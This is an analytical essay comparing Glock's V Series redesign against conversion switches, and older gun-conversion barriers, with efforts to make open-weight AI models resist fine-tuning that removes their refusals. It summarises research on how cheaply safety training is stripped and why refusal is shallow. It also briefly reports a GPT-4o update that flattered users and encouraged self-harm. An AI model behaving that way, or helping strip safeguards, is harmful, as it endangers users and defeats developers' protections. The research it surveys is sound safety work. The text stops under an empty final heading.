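# Anti-conversion pistol design as a model for AI weights that resist safety removal

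## Open model weights, safety training and the comparison with pistols

Glock, the Austrian pistol maker, has redesigned its pistols under pressure from American laws and lawsuits over conversion devices, also called switches. These small, illegal parts make a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger. Artificial intelligence companies face a similar problem when they publish a model for anyone to download. They have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who download it can train the refusals away. The pistol redesign raises the question of whether developers can also build downloadable models that resist this kind of change.

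### What a developer gives away

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is good. The program is ordinary software, and the model's knowledge and behavior depend almost entirely on the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Both sizes are far more than a home graphics card can hold, but anyone can download the files from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging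 Face, a site where developers share models. The page also provides a few lines of code for running them.

That makes Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users reach the model over the internet. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

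Developers of closed models also add separate filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave such filters out, so any safeguard meant to still work after the model is downloaded has to be in the weights.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

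The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Safety training happens at this late stage. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing such requests.

Fine-tuning is also a major reason people download weights. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its own notes to match their style, or a software firm might fine-tune one on its own code. Whoever does it, fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model's output becomes more like the examples supplied. The same method can therefore make a model more likely to refuse requests or more likely to answer them, depending on the examples.

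### Why refusals come out cheaply

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is a product with one factor for each token:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

Safety training could in principle change every factor, but *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that common methods mainly change the early ones. The cause is what the paper calls autoregressive consistency, which means that a base model already tends to continue a text in the way it began. Once the opening words of a refusal are in place, the rest is already probable, so there is little error for training to correct at the later positions, and they change the weights very little. The proof extends this by induction, since a first step that leaves the late positions close to the base model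 leaves the next step in nearly the same situation. After training, the model starts its answers differently but can still continue them as the base model could.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which deleting a particular 3 percent of the weights made safety behaviour collapse, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left the model's abilities intact. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Safety training uses very few examples compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, so further training makes the model drift back towards the behaviour it had before safety training.

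*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits a shallow layer of refusal in selected models and settings. It denies that the evidence shows that post-training (everything after pretraining) changes only style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the same caution. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more computing used for post-training, and its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Post-training on that scale adds real ability, even though the refusal it produces looks shallow.

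### What removal has cost

Safety removal means altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests but remains useful. Researchers first measured its cost in 2023 and 2024, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts several of their results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues achieved a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model fell to about one percent. It also describes a closed commercial model that lost its safety behaviour after fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost a few dollars through the developer's own service.

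Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have not done visibly better. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found, for each, a modification that removed most refusals and kept most of the model's ability. Removing a model's safety training once took time and deep expertise, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes the process as having become dramatically more accessible within a few months.

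There is less evidence about the very largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center article reports that people have removed safety training from Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion weights, and have stripped large open models within days of release. It adds that the outcome at this scale is uncertain and that the stripped model often performs worse. As of July 2026, nobody outside Moonshot could say publicly whether Kimi K3 would resist removal any better. Kimi K3 is too large for home computers, but the article treats this as a logistical problem that disappears when somebody with enough hardware offers a stripped copy as an online service.

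Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data. One collection of general instructions and helpful replies weakened refusal in all 21 runs of a light form of fine-tuning, and the share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for a single narrow task mostly did not weaken refusal, though a set of mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random starting point changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The researchers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activity, which suggests that the models still recognized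 harmful requests but had become less likely to refuse them.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes an explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. Safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions in the space of possible weights. The first steps of an unrelated fine-tune move the weights almost at right angles to those directions and appear safe, but the path of training curves, and later steps move the weights along them.

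### Refusal and ability

Besides protecting a model's refusals, the safeguard discussed so far, a developer can try to keep the model from having or gaining the dangerous ability. The Combating Terrorism Center article distinguishes the two: a model's knowledge limits the harm it could do, and its tendency to comply determines how much of that knowledge users can get. Hossain and colleagues call these ignorance-based and refusal-based safeguards.

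Someone who alters the weights to remove a model's refusals gains immediate access to whatever it learned in pretraining. If the model never learned the subject, they have to teach it, which takes suitable data and some understanding of the field. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out data on entire scientific domains can provide a more durable safeguard, but that filtering does little for simple dispositions such as refusing.

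Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed data on hacking from the model's training but kept the general coding material. The released model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the cuts. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, commends the company for publishing the comparison and calls the effect modest, which seems fair, since the model can still solve four in five of the tasks. The ability is hard to remove partly because hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

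### How strong open models are in late 2026

How much a model stripped of its safety training matters depends on what it can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that it had overtaken models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on the Intelligence Index, a combined score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave its score as 55, ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In early December, EconoTimes put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, but it also gave Kimi a score of only 46 to 47, so this gap may not be on the same scale as the one Willison reported.

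Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, put it at six to seven months in October. At that time, Moonshot had not yet published the Kimi weights, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the leading open model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for the preceding version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

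These figures depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months where the questions were private, and four to six months where they were public. Even if the longer estimates are right, open models have abilities that matter. Epoch AI lists a report from October in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each.

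### The comparison, part by part

Placed side by side, the pistol and the model line up like this:

| Pistol | Open-weight model |
|---|---|
| The host pistol, which already reloads itself after every shot | The base model, which already holds what it learned in pretraining |
| The limit of one shot for each pull of the trigger | The refusal that safety training adds |
| The switch | The modification that removes the refusal |
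| The maker, who can change the pistols it has yet to sell | The developer, who can change the models it has yet to release |
| Existing stock: pistols already sold | Existing stock: weights already downloaded |

No published author appears to draw this comparison, so it should be treated as a hypothesis to test. Guns do come up in the debate over open weights, but in arguments about bans. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* discusses the claim that a ban on dangerous open models would bind only the law-abiding, and compares it to the old slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The article also says that people's ability to remove a safety feature is a poor reason to leave it out, which is relevant to design as well as bans.

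The comparison is closest between the pistol being converted and the base model. Both already contain the part that is hard to build, and conversion removes a limit that the maker placed on it. Redesigning a pistol to resist a conversion switch protects that limit but leaves the self-loading mechanism in place, so the equivalent for a model is a refusal that is harder to remove. Leaving out the ability itself would be like selling a pistol that does not reload itself, which is no use to a buyer who wants a semi-automatic. AI developers may have an option that pistol makers lack, because a language model with no detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses could still serve nearly everyone who uses it.

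The switch is a worse match for modifying a model's weights. It is a physical object with a single illegal purpose, and someone has to make and fit one for each pistol converted. Altering weights is a computation, often the same fine-tuning that legitimate users depend on, so a developer cannot block it outright without spoiling the product for them.

Model weights also differ from pistols because they can be copied, so once one person has removed a model's safeguards, others can download the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, versions with the safeguards removed are available on the same public sites as the originals.

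Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". American gun law has a similar test for whether a pistol is readily converted, based on how much time, skill, equipment and money the conversion takes. Everyone who converts a pistol needs those resources, whereas the first person to remove a model's safeguards can share the modified weights with everyone else. A barrier that would stop almost every individual user may therefore still fail against one well-equipped group that is willing to share.

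## How a pistol is converted and what Glock changed

A semi-automatic pistol, which fires one round for each pull of the trigger, shares most of its mechanism with an automatic one. After each shot from a Glock, the slide (the moving upper part of the pistol) moves back and then forward, ejecting the empty case and loading the next cartridge. The pistol is then ready to fire, but the trigger mechanism prevents another shot until the shooter releases the trigger and pulls it again.

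A switch defeats that last restraint. The BayNet's *New Maryland Gun Laws 2026* reports that the state's new law on convertible pistols defines the device as one that replaces the plate at the back of the slide and interferes with the trigger mechanism, so that a single pull fires more than one round. The City of Philadelphia's *Complaint* (2026) against Glock says a converted pistol can fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute, or 17 rounds in less than a second. Brian O'Hara, the Minneapolis police chief, says in FOX 9's *Despite new Glock models, Minnesota charges ahead with lawsuit against gunmaker* that shooters typically cannot control their aim because of the recoil, and so hit people they never meant to shoot.

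Philadelphia alleges that a switch can cost as little as $20 and that a person with no training can fit one in minutes. As a plaintiff, the city has an incentive to stress how easy this is, but New York's legislators described the problem in much the same way. The state now prohibits the sale of semi-automatic pistols that a person can readily alter "by hand or with common household tools" into machine guns, as Vielkind (2026) reports in *Gun groups sue over NY law that they argue effectively bans a popular Glock*.

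### Why the host pistol matters

According to Orchid Advisors' *New State Firearm Bans! Maryland and Connecticut Laws Target “Machine Gun Convertible Pistols”*, Maryland's law covers only pistols with a cruciform trigger bar, a cross-shaped part that links the trigger to the firing pin. It excludes all hammer-fired pistols, as well as striker-fired pistols (which use a spring-driven pin instead of a hammer) without the bar. The definition in effect describes one company's mechanism, although other makers sell pistols with the same design.

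Glock could not easily remove the bar. The National Rifle Association and other groups are suing to overturn the Maryland law. They argue in their complaint, described in Bloomberg Tax's *NRA, Firearms Advocates Sue Maryland Over State’s Glock Ban*, that every stock Glock has the bar and that it keeps the pistol from firing when dropped. If that is right, the feature that makes the pistol convertible also protects its lawful owner.

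The bar may not divide pistols cleanly, however. In *The GLOCK V Series is Coming*, the Glock Collectors Association says that other striker-fired pistols can be converted too. The laws single out the design that is easiest to convert, or the one that criminals have so far found most convenient.

### What the recovery figures show

The main national figures come from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that traces guns recovered by police. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, part of a larger assessment from January 2025, reports 11,088 conversion devices that police recovered and ATF traced from 2019 to 2023. More than half were from 2023.

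| Year | Devices recovered and traced | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 658 | – |
| 2020 | 148 | −78% |
| 2021 | 1,542 | +942% |
| 2022 | 2,924 | +90% |
| 2023 | 5,816 | +99% |

ATF summarizes this as a rise of 784 percent, which is correct for 2019 to 2023 but depends heavily on the starting year. The rise to 2023 is about 3,830 percent if measured from 2020, and 277 percent if measured from 2021. The yearly figures are more informative, with recoveries roughly doubling in 2022 and again in 2023.

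A second figure, a 570% increase, often appears in the same arguments but has a different baseline. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, takes it from an earlier ATF report that compared 5,454 devices from 2017 to 2021 with the total for the previous five years. That implies an earlier total of only about 814 devices. Philadelphia's complaint misstates the figure as growth between 2017 and 2021. The later ATF series has 2,348 devices for 2019 to 2021, so if both counts measured the same thing, 2017 and 2018 would have to account for the other 3,106, far more than the two years that followed. The agency was probably counting different things, so combining the two percentages into one long trend would be misleading.

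ATF's term covers devices for AR-type rifles as well as pistol switches, and federal law treats a device as a machine gun even when it is not installed in a gun, so ATF's total is not a count of converted pistols or shootings. ATF attributes the increase partly to more devices and partly to police learning to recognize them, but it does not separate the two effects. According to CBS News, ATF did not give conversion devices their own tracing category until 2023, so some of that year's jump may reflect better record-keeping.

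The categories are inconsistent even within the report. One table lists a combined 6,296 machine guns, machine gun parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023, but the yearly figures for conversion devices alone total 8,740. Perhaps police recorded some devices under the pistols they were attached to.

A single large seizure can also distort the totals. North Dakota, one of the least populous states, accounts for 980 of the 11,088 devices, more than three times as many as California. North Dakota police submitted only 17 privately made firearms from 2017 to 2021, a category in which ATF includes conversion devices, so at least 963 of the 980 must have been submitted in 2022 or 2023. One or two large seizures would explain this better than a wave of conversions across the state.

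In a similar case in Minnesota, the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, announced on November 16, 2026, that detectives had seized nearly 1,000 devices (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co.*). That is about ten times the 94 devices that ATF traced from the whole state in five years. *Nearly 1,000 machine gun "switch" kits seized in Hennepin County, sheriff says* (CBS News, 2026) values the seized devices at nearly $400,000, or roughly $400 each, far more than the $20 figure from Philadelphia. Buyers may pay much more than the device costs to make, or the two figures may describe different goods.

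Local figures suggest that the national count misses many devices. Philadelphia's police recovered more than 400 crime guns converted with a switch in the three years before the city's March 2026 complaint, while ATF traced 308 devices from all of Pennsylvania between 2019 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods only partly overlap. The city says that the vast majority of pistols with switches were Glocks. Prosecutions also continue, and *'It concerns me'* (Steffen, 2026) reports at least nine federal cases over conversion devices in southern Ohio in three months.

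ATF's published data show why Glock came under pressure, but they end two years before its new pistols went on sale, so they cannot show whether the redesign has helped.

### The redesign

Glock cut 34 models from its range in April 2025. On October 10, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law against selling convertible pistols. Ten days later Lenny Magill, who runs the retailer GlockStore, announced in a video that Glock would soon replace nearly all its older pistols with a line called the V Series. Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols For New “V Series”* reports his speculation that the new triggers and slides would keep the pistols from accepting a switch. It also describes a notice that then appeared online, in which the distributor Lipsey's told dealers that Glock would stop shipping its third-, fourth- and fifth-generation pistols on November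 30.

Glock confirmed the V Series on October 21 and added that Magill was not authorized to speak for the company. Glock was withdrawing 49 models and variants, according to *Glock Symbolic ‘Whipping Boy’ as Coordinated Attacks by Anti-Gunners on Firearms Manufacturers Continue*, from the trade site News2A. The slim G43, G43X and G48 stayed in production unchanged, according to Army Recognition's *New Glock V Series to replace most of Glocks current pistols*.

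The sixth generation, or Gen6, followed in December. American Rifleman's *Glock Unveils Its GEN6, V-Series Pistols* (2025) lists the Models 17, 19 and 45, plus the 49 for buyers outside the United States, each marked with a V. Most of the changes are unrelated to switches. Glock altered the grip, added a thumb rest, deepened the cuts for holding the slide and improved the mounting for optical sights. To hinder conversion, Glock reshaped the cover plate at the back of the slide and made it from metal instead of plastic. In principle, the plate's new internal shape occupies space that a switch needs.

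The trigger system is unchanged, according to American Rifleman. Every stock Glock has a cruciform bar, according to the Maryland complaint, which was filed months after the new pistols came out. Together, these accounts suggest that Glock obstructed the switch but left in place the mechanism the switch acts on. American Rifleman also reports that the Gen6 pistols do not meet California's requirements.

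Lawful owners lost some compatibility with older parts. Glock's own Performance Trigger, an upgrade the company sells for its earlier pistols, does not fit the new ones, though existing holsters do. American Rifleman's reviewer hardly minded, because Glock had built in most of the improvements the reviewer used to buy from other companies. Bundling the barrier with features customers wanted probably made it easier to sell, though buyers who own many older parts may mind the change more.

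### What Glock has said, and what others infer

In October 2025, Glock did not mention switches when explaining the V Series. News2A's *Confirmed* quotes an email to a Texas dealer saying the series was meant to "establish a baseline of products while simplifying our processes." Gun Tests' *Glock Discontinues Almost All Current Pistol Lines, Rolls Out 'V' Series* quotes a company statement about concentrating on products that would drive "future innovation and growth", the same explanation Glock had given for the cuts in April. Retailers, video makers and gun magazines inferred the connection with conversion, which was reasonable given the timing but remained only an inference for several weeks.

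American Rifleman wrote in December that Glock had been studying the problem for two years before the first official complaint, that the company knew people could overcome any redesign, and that making the pistols "more difficult (though not impossible)" to convert removed a major part of the case against the company. The magazine is published by the National Rifle Association, is openly sympathetic to Glock, and does not name anyone at the company as the source of these statements. They are still notable because even a sympathetic publication describes the barrier as partial.

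Glock first presented the redesign as a simplification of its range, but has since described it as a safety measure. In 2026 court filings in Minnesota, quoted by FOX 9, the company claims to have "made extensive efforts to redesign GLOCK pistols" to prevent the use of conversion devices. In September it also told a federal court that Connecticut's ban on readily converted pistols should not apply to its guns, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. Glock had a strong reason to change its description once it faced lawsuits and sales bans over convertible pistols.

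### Reports of adapted switches

*Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem*, from a concealed-carry website, relayed reports that someone had already adapted the switch to the V Series, with the caution "If true". FOX 9 describes social media posts, within days of the release, that appeared to show the new models modified to fire automatically. Minnesota's attorney general has cited such videos in court and argues that the new models "fail to prevent quick and easy conversion".

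The videos are weak evidence for that claim. FOX 9 quotes one speaker who boasts of being able to build a switch for the new pistol within two weeks, which is only a prediction. A clip that really showed automatic fire would prove that somebody had converted one pistol, but not how long it took, what skill it needed or whether the owner had to alter the gun. People who post such clips want attention, and some gun owners were angry enough about the redesign to enjoy seeing it fail.

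No police laboratory or ATF test of the new pistols appears to be public, and no court is known to have ruled on how hard they are to convert. Everytown, which had pressed Glock to change its design, responded to the October announcement by saying it would call the V Series a milestone only "if testing demonstrates" that the design prevents easy conversion. More than a year later, that condition still seems to be unmet. Open-weight models are easier to test independently, because any researcher with enough computing power can download one.

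Without a test, the reports can be read in two ways. In the first, the barrier has failed because somebody has designed a new switch that goes into a V Series pistol as easily as the old one went into earlier models, and Glock's redesign delayed criminals by a few weeks. Many people make switches with 3D printers, so a working design can spread as a computer file, and later users would not have to repeat the design work. The old switches would be useless in the new pistols, but they cost only $20 each.

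On the second reading, an adapted device works only if its user also alters the pistol. Conversion used to require only attaching a part, but now it also requires work on the gun, which takes some skill and risks ruining an expensive pistol. A single video of a converted V Series pistol is consistent with either reading, so Minnesota's evidence does not settle which is right. American Rifleman's description, "more difficult (though not impossible)", fits the second reading better, but the magazine had not tested how hard the pistols are to convert.

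A useful test would give several people of ordinary skill a new pistol and an adapted device, under police supervision, and record how many succeeded and how long they took. Police records could also help if they noted the generation of each converted Glock. If V Series pistols remained rare among converted guns after several years of sales, that would be evidence for the design, as long as the comparison allowed for how few were in circulation at first. The Hennepin County seizure can't show whether the design works, because millions of older Glocks are still in use and a dealer in switches has plenty of customers without the new model.

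## How earlier barriers to gun conversion held up

Glock's V Series has been on sale for only about a year, but some attempts by governments and gun makers to prevent conversion are more than forty years old. Two American cases concern conversion to automatic fire, as with a switch, and two European cases concern guns that cannot fire live rounds until somebody alters them. There seems to be no consistent count of conversions before and after any of these barriers, so the evidence is mostly seizures, sales records, court files and the opinions of police experts.

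### Open-bolt guns in the United States

Most semi-automatic guns fire from a closed bolt, meaning the bolt is already forward, sealing the cartridge in the chamber, when the shooter pulls the trigger. In an open-bolt gun, a design used in many submachine guns, the bolt stays at the rear until the trigger releases it to run forward and fire the cartridge. By the early 1980s, several companies were selling American civilians open-bolt semi-automatics that relied on one or two small components to stop the gun after each shot.

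In Ruling 82-2, ATF (1982) classed the KG-9 pistol as a machine gun. The National Firearms Act, the main federal law on machine guns, covers any weapon that shoots automatically, is designed to do so, or can be readily restored to do so. ATF took "restored" to apply only to guns that had once fired automatically, which the KG-9 had not, so it relied on the word "designed". It interpreted that word to include guns with features that allow automatic fire after a simple change to their existing parts. ATF applied the same interpretation to the SM10 and SM11A1 pistols and the SAC carbine in Ruling 82-8 later that year (ATF, 1982), and to the YAC STEN MK II carbine, which shared its design with a wartime British submachine gun, in Ruling 83-5 (ATF, 1983).

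ATF began regulating the open-bolt versions as machine guns. It did not order a redesign, but makers who wanted to keep selling to ordinary customers switched to closed-bolt designs. A closed-bolt gun needs a separate action to release each shot, so the limit on firing became part of the working mechanism instead of depending on one small component.

ATF exempted KG-9s made before January 19, 1982, and the SM10 and its relatives if they were made before June 21 of that year. It wrote that it had "reexamined" the SM10 group, which suggests that it had looked at those guns earlier and allowed them. ATF gave the STEN carbine no exemption. In a 1994 ruling on a shotgun, ATF explained that such rulings apply retroactively unless they specifically provide otherwise, so a STEN carbine of this make counts as a machine gun no matter when it was made.

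Exempt guns were still causing disputes four decades after the rulings. A technical report by ATF (2023), filed in a federal prosecution that March, lists a KG-9 and two SM10s as suspected machine guns. TheGunMag, the magazine of a gun-rights group, describes another gun from the same case, an SM11A1, as legal. The ATF examiner loaded the SM11A1 with up to five cartridges at a time, and it fired one shot per trigger pull in every test. The magazine calls the examiner's conclusions about the open-bolt guns "extremely strange". It is a partisan source, but the dispute does show that two pistols that look identical can have different legal status because a factory assembled them on different dates.

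This case is weak evidence about how well barriers work. ATF gave no figures in the rulings for how many people had converted open-bolt guns, and no published study appears to have compared those guns with their closed-bolt successors. The rulings show that a legal classification can push makers to change a mechanism, but it is unknown whether the change reduced the number of illegal machine guns.

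### The AR-15 and the auto sear

The AR-15 is the civilian counterpart of the M16, the American military rifle. The two share much of their construction, but they differ in the receiver (the body that holds the mechanism) and in the fire-control parts, which govern how the trigger releases each shot. These differences were a barrier to conversion that was part of the design from the start. Makers had a strong legal reason to keep it, because a rifle that fires automatically is a machine gun under the National Firearms Act.

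Some makers weakened the barrier between civilian and military rifles themselves. In a notice reprinted in its handbook, ATF reports finding M16 fire-control parts in AR-15-type rifles from Colt and at least three other companies. Most of the rifles with a full set of these parts would fire automatically after a trivial change, and some might do so unexpectedly. ATF told owners to replace the military parts with civilian ones, which were commercially available. Because M16 parts fit the civilian rifles, the barrier lasted only as long as makers and owners kept the two sets of parts separate.

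The auto sear was a small device that companies sold separately under several trade names. In Ruling 81-4, ATF found that adding one was enough to convert certain AR-15-type rifles if the factory had already installed M16 parts. ATF then classed the device itself as a machine gun, as federal law now does with pistol switches. Here ATF acted against the added part, whereas with the open-bolt guns it had acted against the gun itself.

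ATF also exempted auto sears made before a cutoff date, but later narrowed the exemption in an editor's note. Possessing an auto sear of any age together with certain M16 parts counts as possessing a machine gun under the law.

| Ruling | What ATF classed as a machine gun | Exempt if made before |
|---|---|---|
| 81-4 | Auto sears for AR-15-type rifles | November 1, 1981 |
| 82-2 | KG-9 pistol | January 19, 1982 |
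| 82-8 | SM10 and SM11A1 pistols, SAC carbine | June 21, 1982 |
| 83-5 | YAC STEN MK II carbine | No exemption |

Even the narrowed exemption may not be secure. RocketFFL, a commercial site that advises gun dealers, reports that several courts have ruled that ATF has no power to exempt the older sears, although the agency still seems to treat them as exempt. The site is a weak authority on case law, but its warning to "proceed with extreme caution" suggests how unsettled an owner's legal position remains.

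People still convert AR-type rifles, but ATF's published tracing figures do not separate rifle conversion devices from pistol switches. Without a separate count, or any estimate of conversions in the 1970s, nobody can say how much the built-in differences have helped. They did not eliminate demand for devices that get around them.

### Deactivated guns in Europe

Deactivation turns a working gun into a collector's piece by permanently disabling its essential parts. Until 2016, each European country decided for itself how thorough the work had to be. Florquin and King (2018) found in *From Legal to Lethal*, a Small Arms Survey report, that some officially approved methods took far less skill and effort to reverse than others. By 1972, West German police were already seizing reactivated service pistols that had reached civilians as deactivated surplus, and the seizures eventually ended the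 sales. In 2000, the European Commission noted that most member states wanted common technical standards, but the European Union took another fifteen years to adopt them.

The terrorist attacks in Paris in January 2015 changed that. Amedy Coulibaly, who attacked a kosher supermarket, had two automatic rifles and six pistols. They were acoustic expansion weapons, real guns altered to fire only blanks for use in films and historical re-enactments. People often describe them as reactivated, though strictly speaking they had never been deactivated. Most came from the surplus stocks of the former Czechoslovak army. A properly deactivated gun has all its essential parts locked, while an acoustic weapon keeps a working firing mechanism behind an obstruction. Florquin and King judge the acoustic weapon significantly easier to restore.

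Slovakia allowed any adult with an identity document to buy these guns, including online. One Slovak dealer sent more than 4,000 packages to 24 EU countries between January 2013 and November 2014, although some may have contained only accessories. Florquin and King also cite a Flemish Peace Institute estimate that dealers may have legally sold up to 14,000 acoustic weapons across Europe after 2013.

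The EU first dealt with deactivation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2403* (2015) sets out which parts to disable on each type of gun and requires an official body to check, mark and certify the result. It has applied since April 8, 2016. Guns deactivated before that date had to meet the new standard only if their owners put them on the market or moved them to another member state.

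Some governments thought the prescribed work was too weak. The European Commission set up a group of national experts in September 2016, and practitioners from the member states put a revised version through a five-week stress test in February and March 2017. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/337* (2018) followed. Its stated aim was to prevent reactivation "with the use of ordinary tools". According to the Commission, the test mainly led to a decision to reorganize the instructions by type of gun. The regulation does not report how many guns the testers tried to reactivate or how often they succeeded, so the test is better evidence that the instructions are clear than that the barrier is strong.

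Guns deactivated to the new standard seem to have lost their appeal. For *Monitoring the Response to Converted Firearms in Europe*, Jongleux and Florquin (2020) interviewed officials in five EU countries, Kosovo and North Macedonia, and most said that deactivated weapons were no longer common in seizures. This is encouraging, but it is based on officials' recollections rather than counts. Many countries still had no system for recording whether a seized gun was a conversion, and their laboratories examined only some of the guns that police brought in.

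Police were also targeting the Slovak guns through Operation Mars, a joint European campaign that began in 2014 and led to 160 arrests and 635 seized firearms in one phase. Slovakia had meanwhile banned online sales of acoustic weapons and required dealers to record who bought them. A fall in seizures could come from any of these measures. The new standards also arrived unevenly. The EU amended its main firearms law in 2017 to put acoustic weapons back in the legal category they had belonged to before alteration, but by April 2020 only 17 member states had reported fully adopting the amended law.

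The stricter standard also burdened lawful owners. The price of deactivation in Czechia almost doubled, and collectors could no longer take the guns apart to look at the mechanism. Officials feared that people would keep unwanted live guns at home instead of paying to have them deactivated. A black market also appeared for guns deactivated under the old rules, and sellers in France and Germany offered them on classified-ad sites.

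### From acoustic weapons to Flobert guns

Slovak sales records give the clearest evidence in any of the four cases that conversion moves to other models. In 2014, acoustic weapons made up about half the guns sold by one of the country's largest gun shops. After Slovakia tightened its rules in July 2015, the shop sold mostly real guns altered to fire Flobert ammunition, a weak cartridge developed for indoor target shooting. Many of these guns required no permit. Flobert guns made up 70 percent of the shop's sales from July 2015 to March 2016 and 80 percent over the following year.

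Both products began as the same kind of gun. Sellers had devised another alteration that placed a real weapon in a lightly regulated category, and criminals soon found they could reverse it too. The man who shot nine people dead in Munich in July 2016 used a Glock that a Slovak dealer had sold as a Flobert gun. Dutch officials told Jongleux and Florquin that seizures of converted Flobert guns had risen sharply since 2016.

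Figures from the forensic laboratory in Amsterdam allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The laboratory examined 57 converted pistols and revolvers in 2014, 18 percent of the total, and 43 in the first five months of 2019, or 39 percent. The monthly average rose from about five to nearly nine. The laboratory counted every kind of converted handgun together, so the rise does not mean that deactivation standards failed. It does suggest that shutting off some sources had not reduced the city's overall supply, unless the police had begun sending in a larger share of the converted guns they found.

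Some Slovak vendors tried converting modern guns into muzzle-loaders, which the shooter loads from the front of the barrel with loose powder. Demand from criminals was limited, and Jongleux and Florquin think this was probably because the guns were hard to convert back. One was used in a shooting in Slovakia. Still, the limited demand is rare evidence that difficulty itself deters converters, since the muzzle-loaders came from the same country and trade as the Flobert guns that sold so well.

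### Blank-firing pistols

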